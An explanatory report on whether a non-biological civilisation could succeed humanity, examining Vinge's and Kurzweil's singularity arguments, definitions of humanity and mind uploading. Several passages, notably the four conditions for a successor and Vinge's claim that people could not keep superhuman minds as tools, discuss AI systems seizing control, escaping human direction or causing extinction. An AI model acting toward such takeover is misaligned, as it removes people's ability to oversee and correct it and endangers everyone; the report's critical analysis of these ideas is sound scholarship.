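# Could a Non-Biological Civilisation Succeed Humanity? Nanotechnology, AI and the Singularity Literature

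## What it would mean for machines to succeed humanity

Some writers on technology expect machines more intelligent than people to succeed humanity. The result would be a non-biological, or post-biological, civilisation, in which machines do the thinking, the work and the reproducing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to end the human era, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected humans to merge with their machines.

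This report tests the tentative answer that machines could succeed humanity. A civilisation of machines seems compatible with known physics, and artificial intelligence looks like the most plausible way to get one. Building things atom by atom, or copying human brains into computers, would offer other routes but may not be necessary. It doesn't follow that machines will succeed humanity, still less that they will do so soon or that anyone should want them to.

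### The terms

The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop working. People would then be in roughly the position of a family dog, which can predict dinner quite well but cannot predict that its household will move because interest rates fell.

Although the term "singularity" comes from mathematics, it does not require anything to become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, shows how the infinite version arises. Suppose human-level machines take over the design of computer chips, and each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, by which time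 speed would have passed every finite limit. Physical law would stop the process well before then, but machines could still end up far beyond human capacity, which is all the forecasts require.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which each generation of machines designs a better one, faster than the previous generation did. The argument, which Chalmers takes from the statistician I. J. Good, is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Many writers call the explosion itself the "singularity". It is clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for the possible cause and "Singularity" for the effect on human affairs.

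"Nanotechnology" has two senses. The US government brochure *Nanotechnology in Action* (2026) defines the ordinary one as the understanding and control of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres; a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. At that scale, some materials become stronger, conduct heat better or change colour as their size changes, according to *About Nanotechnology*, a web page from the same programme. Manufacturers already use such materials in textiles and sports equipment, without controlling where each atom goes.

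In the strong sense, nanotechnology means atomically precise manufacturing (APM), which is making large objects under programmed control with every atom in its intended place. Singularity forecasts use the word in this sense. One scheme for moving a mind into a computer, for instance, has tiny robots attach themselves to individual neurons, learn what each one does and take its place. A forecaster who cites stain-resistant trousers as a step towards APM is talking about a different kind of nanotechnology.

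Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2008). The term comes from computing, where an emulator lets a modern laptop play 1980s console games by reproducing what the old hardware did with its stored information. A simulation only has to match the outward behaviour, by any means that works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

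### Replacement and conversion

Machines could succeed humanity by replacement, in which AIs with no human past take over from people, or by conversion, in which people become machines by merging with them or being copied into them. Vinge's essay allows for both, and Kurzweil forecasts conversion.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) distinguishes two ways the human species could go extinct. Humans might transform into something that no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*, or they might die out with no meaningful replacement or continuation. Conversion into machines belongs in the first category. Replacement by machines doesn't fit either category very well, because humans would die out but something they made would carry on.

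If no member of *Homo sapiens* were alive some centuries from now, but machines ran the power stations, did physics, wrote music and maintained the archives of human history, would humanity have gone extinct?

On some definitions, machines could replace all biological humans without humanity going extinct. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill extend "human" to any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On a minimal definition, extinction means that instances of humanity existed at one time and none exist at a later time. Combined with Bostrom's definition, this implies that an AI that killed every person on Earth would not have caused human extinction,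 since the AI would itself be an instance of humanity. The same follows from Greaves and MacAskill's definition if the AI counts as a descendant and has comparable moral status. Torres doesn't find this reassuring, because more than eight billion people would still have died.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the opposite answer in *‘Humanity’*. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if uploads or AIs replaced people, even if the machines could do everything that people did. It would also end if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, even though the species would survive. Finneron-Burns considers the obvious objection that if art, science and happiness all continue, it shouldn't matter what kind of body they continue in. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she replies that it may not matter at all from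 the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

That reply will satisfy some readers and strike others as prejudice. Both sides agree on every fact about the imagined planet, so those facts can't settle their dispute about what is worth continuing.

Conversion has the same problem at the scale of one person. In destructive uploading, a machine slices a frozen brain, records its structure layer by layer and loads the result into a computer, where something wakes up with the original's memories. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls it the optimistic view that the person has survived and the pessimistic view that the person has died and left a copy. If the pessimists are right, a world in which everybody uploads is a world in which everybody dies and digital copies take their place, which is replacement. The distinction between replacement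 and conversion therefore depends on an unsettled question about personal identity.

### Four conditions for a successor

Suppose someone claims that a particular kind of machine could succeed humanity. At least four things would have to be true:

1. The machines have minds able to do all the work that a civilisation needs.
2. They have a material base that they can maintain and extend.
3. They inherit something from humanity, whether persons, culture or values.
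4. Control actually passes to them.

To succeed humanity, machine minds would need a broad range of abilities more than brilliance. A system that could prove theorems but not keep a waterworks running would fall short. The machines would have to notice when a pump sounds wrong, decide which district gets the electricity and work out what to do when the usual ore runs out. They would not have to be conscious, since the condition concerns only what they can do. Strictly speaking, they would not need superhuman intelligence either. A large population of brain emulations, each no cleverer than the person it came from, might meet this condition. Machines could therefore conceivably succeed humanity without a Singularity, and a Singularity might not lead to succession if people somehow stayed in charge of it.

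Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, tests whether AIs could maintain their own material base by asking what would happen if every human suddenly dropped dead. A self-sufficient AI population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. On hardware like today's, it would need robots to repair the power grid and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the next data centre. AIs capable of running power stations might still fail if people had kept that job for themselves and the necessary robots did not exist. APM would make the material base far more compact, and Cotra can imagine machines that eventually copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But ordinary mines and factories would be enough if the machines could run all of them.

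To succeed humanity, machines would have to inherit something from it. If humanity died out and machines from another star settled the empty planet, they would come after us without succeeding us. The strongest form of inheritance would be for individual people to live on through what Sandberg and Bostrom call a person emulation, a model of one particular mind. Machines could also inherit human values. Bostrom allows that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential disaster if new forms of intelligent life continue and expand on what people valued. Culture is the easiest thing to inherit. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) treats artificial intelligence as a product of cultural evolution, and on that view any AI that people build starts out with some human inheritance. This is a weak requirement, because a machine that has learned from human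 writing could use what it knows about us against us.

Control means the final say over what to build, where the energy goes and which machines to switch off. It is distinct from the material base, and machines could have either without the other. Cotra notes that AIs might take over the world and hold it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Machines that could survive alone might also go on taking instructions, as extraordinarily capable tools. Control could pass to machines without people disappearing. Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation from the machines, life alongside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent systems themselves. In all of these except possibly isolation, ordinary biological humans no longer decide how the world runs. Dick's definition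 of a postbiological universe also allows for some biological minds to remain, although most intelligence in it has moved beyond flesh and blood.

### Possible, likely, soon, desirable

Here, a future is realistic if it is compatible with physical law and a believable chain of steps leads to it. Calling a future realistic is a stronger claim than calling it possible, and a much weaker one than calling it certain. Arguments about succession tend to shift between these claims, so it helps to ask which one each argument could support.

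Whether a successor is possible is a question for physics, engineering and neuroscience. The arguments concern how far intelligence can rise, whether machines can place atoms reliably, and how much biological detail a working copy of a brain would need.

Showing that something is likely takes more than showing that it is possible. Bostrom links the two with the Technological Completion Conjecture, according to which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. In this picture, development is like pouring sand into a box. How you pour affects where the sand lands first, but the box fills if you keep pouring. Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false, since some possible technologies may be too hard to develop even with unlimited time, and others may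 never get built. Even if it is true, it would imply only that people eventually get the capability, not that anyone uses it.

Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to each step of the argument for superintelligence. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think the outcome unlikely because they expect governments to step in. Its likelihood depends largely on economics and politics: whether firms gain by removing people from production altogether, whether institutions would hand over decisions, and whether machines would seize control if nobody offered it.

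When this might happen is a separate question. Chalmers reads "before long" as "within centuries", which is much looser than the decades that singularity writers usually have in mind. One can also be more certain of an outcome than of its date. In Bostrom's example, a traveller's position an hour into her journey is anyone's guess, but she will certainly have arrived after five. The relevant evidence on timing includes how quickly research pays off as machines take over more of it, and how earlier dated predictions turned out. A missed deadline is a reason to distrust the method that produced the date, but very weak evidence about whether the event can happen at all.

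None of this shows that succession would be good. For this reason, Bostrom avoids calling growing technological capability "progress" and prefers the neutral "technological development". Whether someone wants machine succession is also separate from whether they expect it. Successionism, the view that humanity should accept or seek its replacement by a better non-biological intelligence, needs a separate argument, which depends on whether the machines would have experiences and on how one defines humanity. Torres observes that two people may both say that human extinction must not happen and still want opposite futures, because one hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to create the species that will replace it.

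## Vinge's case that superhuman intelligence ends the human era

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based his case on two older ideas, one from the mathematician John von Neumann and one from Good.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

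Von Neumann's contribution is a single sentence, reported second-hand. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Vinge noticed that the remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, and thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would accumulate more technical riches than they could absorb.

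Good supplied the mechanism for Vinge's argument, an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

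In an earlier essay, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one.

Vinge's complaint that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences is a little unfair. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Vinge mainly added a date for the explosion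 and a reason why nobody could stop it.

### The argument in steps

Vinge didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving, and within about thirty years it will be powerful enough to support greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Given that hardware, at least one of several routes will lead to such an intelligence.
3. If people can create it, somebody will, because automation gives too large a competitive advantage to pass up.
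4. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much faster, and part of that progress is the creation of still more intelligent entities.
5. People could not keep such entities as tools.
6. Therefore, soon after the first greater-than-human intelligence appears, people stop shaping events and the human era ends.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

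Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network could wake up together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers could become so close that the users could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. This last route depends much less on computer hardware than the others, so the argument might hold even if chips stopped improving. But an improved human would still be biological, so Vinge's human era could end, at least at first, without a non-biological civilisation taking over.

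Vinge based the speed-up in step 4 on an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that machines running such simulations even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

Vinge argued that competition would defeat attempts to prevent this. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified, he wrote, work would continue because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first.

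This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is weaker against an agreement among all countries, because if each could check that the others were complying, there would be no rival to make the ban pointless. Vinge doesn't consider that case. Competition also gives people a reason to try to build superhuman intelligence but doesn't ensure that they can, just as alchemists had a strong incentive to turn lead into gold and still failed.

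The same competition could make the event more dangerous. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. As each spied on the other with ever better technology, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took very big risks. He thought such a race might be an extinction event.

Vinge also doubted that people could keep a far more capable mind as a tool, any more than rabbits could use people as tools.

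### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguishes two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, the figure he uses, it would live through nearly two years in every minute of outside time. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

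Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say what it would be like. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would take about nine hours. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

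This distinction exposes a gap in the argument. Weak superhumanity is easier to reach, since anyone with a human-level machine could wait for faster hardware. But Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the world after the Singularity. To get from one to the other, a fast human-like mind would have to work out how to build a better kind of mind, and Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed gives reason to doubt that extra thinking time would be enough.

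Unlike dogs, people went from astrolabes to quantum mechanics in the past thousand years with much the same brains. But that progress took many people and many experiments. A month-long experiment would still take a month if the experimenter thought a million times faster, and to the experimenter it would feel like 80,000 years.

The philosopher Max More raised a similar doubt in 1998. He found human-level AI fairly plausible but questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. Vinge replied that most people he talked to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence.

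### What becomes of people

Vinge says physical extinction is possible but may not be the scariest outcome. He reasons from the ways people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs for things of about human intelligence, such as running a device or handling the lower functions of a larger mind. Some of these workers might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. None would have to be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

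In the best case Vinge can imagine, humans become their own successors. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even have the illusion of being masters of godlike slaves. Everyone else could live more or less forever.

But Vinge sees a problem with living forever. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. He also wonders what fellow-feeling a mind that kept growing could eventually have for the person it started as. He expects strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He says this looks like a happy dream from one angle and much like his worst case from another. This matters for the question of inheritance because, even on Vinge's kindest assumptions, it is unclear how much of any particular person would last.

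### Amplifying people

Vinge recommended paying more attention to the routes that build on people, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

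Vinge made practical suggestions, such as admitting teams of people and computers to chess tournaments and designing computers that don't require users to sit in one spot. He said a direct link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. Of everything on his list, he thought the internet was moving fastest and might reach the Singularity first.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was also clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. He thought that millions of years of evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) argued that amplified researchers might at least keep up with events as the runaway approached. He also described a friend who said he would trust only himself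 to go first if people were going to turn themselves into gods.

### Signs that it would not happen

Vinge described what he would expect to see if he were wrong, and cited a 1992 workshop where specialists disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. Most thought computers would match it in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could fall short by a factor of ten billion.

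Vinge expected that if that minority was right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is more complex than the last, so engineers have to automate more of the design work. If they couldn't, hardware would stop improving. People would have some very powerful machines, but no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

If chips stopped improving because engineers could not make transistors any smaller, that would be little evidence about whether machines can do design work. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, distinguished that case from one in which software fails. In his scenario, large software projects collapse more and more spectacularly, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier is in sight. In 2040, its ageing enthusiasts are still waiting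 for the Singularity.

Vinge had earlier turned the worry into a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If so, each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, and making the hardware about a thousand times more powerful adds only ten times that amount. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, and he pointed out that "effectiveness" was undefined.

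He also wrote that the Singularity was probably on its way if builders of very large systems turned from deterministic engineering to unpredictable methods modelled on biology. That has largely happened in AI. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, which developers train on enormous numbers of examples and whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry. So one obstacle that Vinge took seriously, that programmers would never get beyond conventional software engineering, now looks much smaller, though a runaway need not follow.

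### The 1998 exchange

Five years after Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and then anyone could join a two-week debate on an email list.

Much of the argument in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) was about speed. Hanson took Vinge to claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and gave two reasons for doubt. Growth accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and over the past century computers became vastly faster without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers might simply not have contributed enough yet to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate,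 the economy might double every two years. That would be roughly ten times faster than today, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge.

Hanson held that a creature with human-level thought could understand superhuman minds, at least slowly and in a general way. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that such minds would be unknowable, but a milder view had come to seem more plausible to him. On that view, a superhuman might be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

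Finney argued that partial understanding may be possible. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they avoid large animals, which helps them escape a person with a net. Perhaps people could predict superhuman minds to about the same extent.

Vinge explained that he used "singularity" partly to mean a horizon of prediction, where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He preferred the word to "horizon" because "horizon" suggests that the person approaching it arrives unchanged. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, which is a greater change than the word "enhancement" suggests.

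Machines could take over in a way that everybody saw coming, so succession does not require a horizon of prediction. If nothing beyond that horizon could be predicted, it would even undermine Vinge's own account of what happens to people, since he would have no grounds for expecting whales, slaves or anything else. He speculated anyway, and said that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death.

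Under questioning, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring progress qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair, because the two points, though much easier to defend than the 1993 essay, don't include a sudden takeover or the end of the human era.

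Vinge also softened his position on control after the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that humans don't really dominate bacteria, despite being far more intelligent. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might coexist, perhaps because superhumans would rather live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star. But he worried that second-rate superhumans might get stuck here with us. So step 5 could be true and the conclusion still false, because a mind that nobody controls may not want to run human affairs.

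Vinge gave the least detail about how superhumans would meet their physical needs. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that they would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power, Vinge replied that it seemed plausible they would soon have their own infrastructure, but he didn't say who would build it or from what materials.

Nanotechnology plays a very small part in Vinge's argument and does not fill that gap. In his 1993 essay, he credits the engineer Eric Drexler with insight into how far technology might go, but names nanotechnology only in a parenthesis, where Drexler jokes that governments with such powers might decide they no longer need citizens. In 1998 Vinge agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because the things people wanted to build would become too complicated for them to design.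 In 2007 he said that general assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from individual atoms, would probably never arrive if AI failed.

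## Kurzweil's case that humans merge with their machines

Nanotechnology matters far more to Kurzweil than to Vinge, because Kurzweil expects it to put computers in people's brains. He concludes from a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns that machine intelligence will vastly exceed biological intelligence before the middle of this century. He also expects people to merge with the machines and so keep up with them. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

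### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil claims that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. For instance, engineers drew the first computers on paper, and later engineers used computers to design better ones. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount.

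Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by expecting linear progress. His favourite example is the human genome. He writes in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so many expected the job to take a century or more. They finished within the planned fifteen years because their tools kept getting faster.

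His mathematical model is short. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Then:

- V = aW (computing power is proportional to knowledge)
- dW/dt = bV (knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially, as W = W₀e^(abt). Computing power grows at the same exponential rate.

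Kurzweil thought the real growth was faster still. His plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He attributed this acceleration to success attracting more money. To model it, he added a term for spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate r, so that dW/dt = bNV. The growth rate of knowledge then also rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth.

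The solution to that equation is W = W₀ exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)], where k is the initial growth rate. Kurzweil printed a different solution, in which the exponent rises only with the square of time. The slip is odd because it makes his conclusion weaker than his assumptions allow.

Kurzweil's case for exponential growth depends on the assumption that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, however much people already know. Suppose instead that new ideas get harder to find, so that the rate is proportional to the square root of computing power. Knowledge would then eventually grow with the square of time, and waiting ten times as long would yield roughly a hundred times as much. That is still a large increase, but it isn't exponential. Kurzweil can't show from the equations which assumption is right, so he has to rely on the historical record.

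He also applies the law to progress in general, saying that its rate doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first would contribute 20 years, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. This claim is much shakier than the one about computers, because engineers can measure calculations per second per dollar, but nobody has an agreed unit for progress.

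### One technology after another

The obvious objection is that exponential growth always runs into a limit, as when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil agrees that this happens to every individual technology. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limit. He expected even Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end by 2019.

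But computing has continued through several changes of technology. Kurzweil counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. As one nears its limit, researchers put more money into finding the next, which is often already in use in some niche. In essays reissued in 2020, he describes how engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and still keep the vacuum. By then, transistors were already sold in portable radios. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth technology.

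A chain of S-curves can add up to roughly exponential growth if each successor arrives in time and goes much further than the last. Kurzweil accepts this condition in his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. He says a forecaster has to check, before extending a trend, that new technologies are available to support it and will not saturate. Four successful transitions from one technology to the next are encouraging, but they are a small sample from which to promise a fifth and a sixth.

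Kurzweil also accepts that physics sets a final limit on computing, but thinks it is very far away. In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the best possible two-pound computer could do 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times his figure for all human brains combined.

### The six epochs

Kurzweil places computing in a history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

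1. Physics and chemistry: information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: information in DNA.
3. Brains: information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter for computing.

Each epoch uses the products of the one before and moves faster. Kurzweil estimates that evolution added about a cubic inch of brain to the most advanced mammals every hundred thousand years, while engineers were doubling computer capacity every year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says humanity is still in the fourth epoch. The fifth begins when a machine passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart.

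Kurzweil's six epochs organise history reasonably well, but they are weak evidence for a merger. The first four have happened and the last two are forecasts, and the pattern would hold equally well if technology continued without people in the fifth.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

Kurzweil dates the Singularity by comparing the computing power of machines with that of brains. The forecasting research group AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. With his estimate for a single brain added, it goes like this:

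1. One brain does about 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he used 10^16, the top of a range starting at 10^14 that he based on working models of particular brain regions.
2. All of humanity does about 10^26, counting ten billion people.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
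4. The world will by then spend at least $10^12 a year on computing, enough for 10^9 purchases of $1,000 each.
5. So each year's new machines will add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second, as much as every living human brain combined.

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 rather than to this earlier point, because he thinks the earlier computing capacity would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

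AI Impacts asks why a billion is the right number. If machines equal to all of humanity arrived every year in the early 2030s, it is hard to see why life would go on much as before for another decade. The group also points out that Kurzweil compares all existing brains with the computers built in a single year, when he should count all the computers in use, though this matters less because computers last only a few years.

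A bigger problem is the speed that the last stage requires. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, and fitting them between the early 2030s and 2045 means one every five months or so. In 2024, Kurzweil put the rate at one about every sixteen months. At that rate, thirty doublings take forty years and end in the 2070s. If we keep his estimate of capacity for the early 2030s and apply the slower rate, the machines built in 2045 would have about a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, which is a millionth of what he forecast.

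The 2024 book also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Doubling every year would have made the figure more than 250,000. So computing kept improving exponentially, but the growth rate did not keep rising, as it must for Kurzweil's date to hold. He still places the Singularity in 2045, but he now describes it as people extending their minds millions of times over, a less demanding target than a billion times all human intelligence.

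Kurzweil's forecast is not very sensitive to errors about the brain's complexity. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that tiny structures inside neurons perform quantum computations, which would make a brain much harder for machines to match. Kurzweil replied that if neurons were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, machines would match them only about nine years later, and that even a factor of a billion would delay them by only about 24 years. If computing power doubled every sixteen months, the delays would be about 13 and 40 years.

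All of these sums measure only how many calculations the hardware could do. They leave out whether anyone would know what to have it calculate, and Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. They also leave out the robots needed for physical work, such as mending a water pump. Institutions are missing too, so the total would still be 10^26 if a government owned most of the world's computers, taxed them heavily or forbade certain uses.

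Kurzweil doesn't think institutions will make much difference. He compares objections to stem-cell research to stones in a stream, which the water flows around, and points out that computing improved smoothly through the wars and the depression of the twentieth century. That record is decent evidence that politics doesn't easily stop computers from getting cheaper, but much weaker evidence that governments would allow billions of robots into their citizens' heads.

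### How the merger would work

Kurzweil's merger begins with nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller. He expected them by around 2030, though whether anyone can build them is a separate question. A person would swallow them or have them injected, and billions would travel through the brain's capillaries and settle close to its neurons.

They would then need to communicate with those neurons. Kurzweil points to "neuron transistors" from the Max Planck Institute, which can detect that a nearby neuron is firing, make it fire, or stop it from firing, without touching it. Researchers there used them to control the movements of a living leech. The experiment shows signals passing in both directions, though in an animal very different from a person.

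One early use would be virtual reality. The nanobots would block the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and substitute the ones an imaginary place would produce. When the person decided to walk, the nanobots would also intercept the brain's signals to the legs, and a virtual leg would move while the real one stayed still.

The same equipment could extend thought. Nanobots on a wireless network could pass signals between two neurons that have no physical link, in effect creating a new connection in the brain. They could also link neurons to artificial networks outside the skull. In an early talk published by the website Edge, Kurzweil describes links in billions of places rather than a single "thin pipe" between a brain and a computer, and he imagines the brain's hundred trillion connections multiplying a millionfold.

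By 2024 Kurzweil had put more emphasis on the cloud, the large remote computers that people use over a network. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to layers of simulated neurons running on those computers.

After that, the biological part of a person's mind stays about the same size while the artificial part keeps growing. If the two start out equal and the artificial part doubles every year, it does about a thousand times as much calculating as the brain after ten years, and about a million times as much after twenty. The person is still alive, but nearly all of their thinking now happens in machines. At some point, losing the brain might make little practical difference, although people disagree about whether the same person would carry on.

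A small biological part might direct a huge artificial part that does most of the calculating, much as a captain steers a container ship while supplying almost none of the force that moves it. The biological part might also end up with no control. The growth figures are compatible with both outcomes.

Kurzweil's timeline also poses a problem for his case. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, but people to connect their brains to the cloud only in the 2030s. In his 2024 book, he expects superhuman AI to help engineer that connection. For some years, then, machines more capable than people would exist outside anyone's head, and the merger would depend on their cooperation. Vinge's worry about keeping such machines as tools applies to those years. In the questions and answers accompanying his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that protection from a "pathological" AI would take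 a still more intelligent AI, though he refers readers to the book for a fuller strategy.

### Why Kurzweil calls the result human

Kurzweil insists that the civilisation after the Singularity will still be human. One reason is that people will have made the machines, partly by copying the design of their own brains, so the new intelligence will come out of what he calls the human-machine civilisation. Another is that he defines humanity as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations. By that definition, replacing our neurons would be a very human thing to do.

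Both reasons support a broader conclusion than Kurzweil needs. Like the broad definitions of humanity that Torres discussed, they could make an AI count as human even after every person had died. Kurzweil can therefore call almost any machine successor human, but that would give little comfort to people who hoped to live to see that future.

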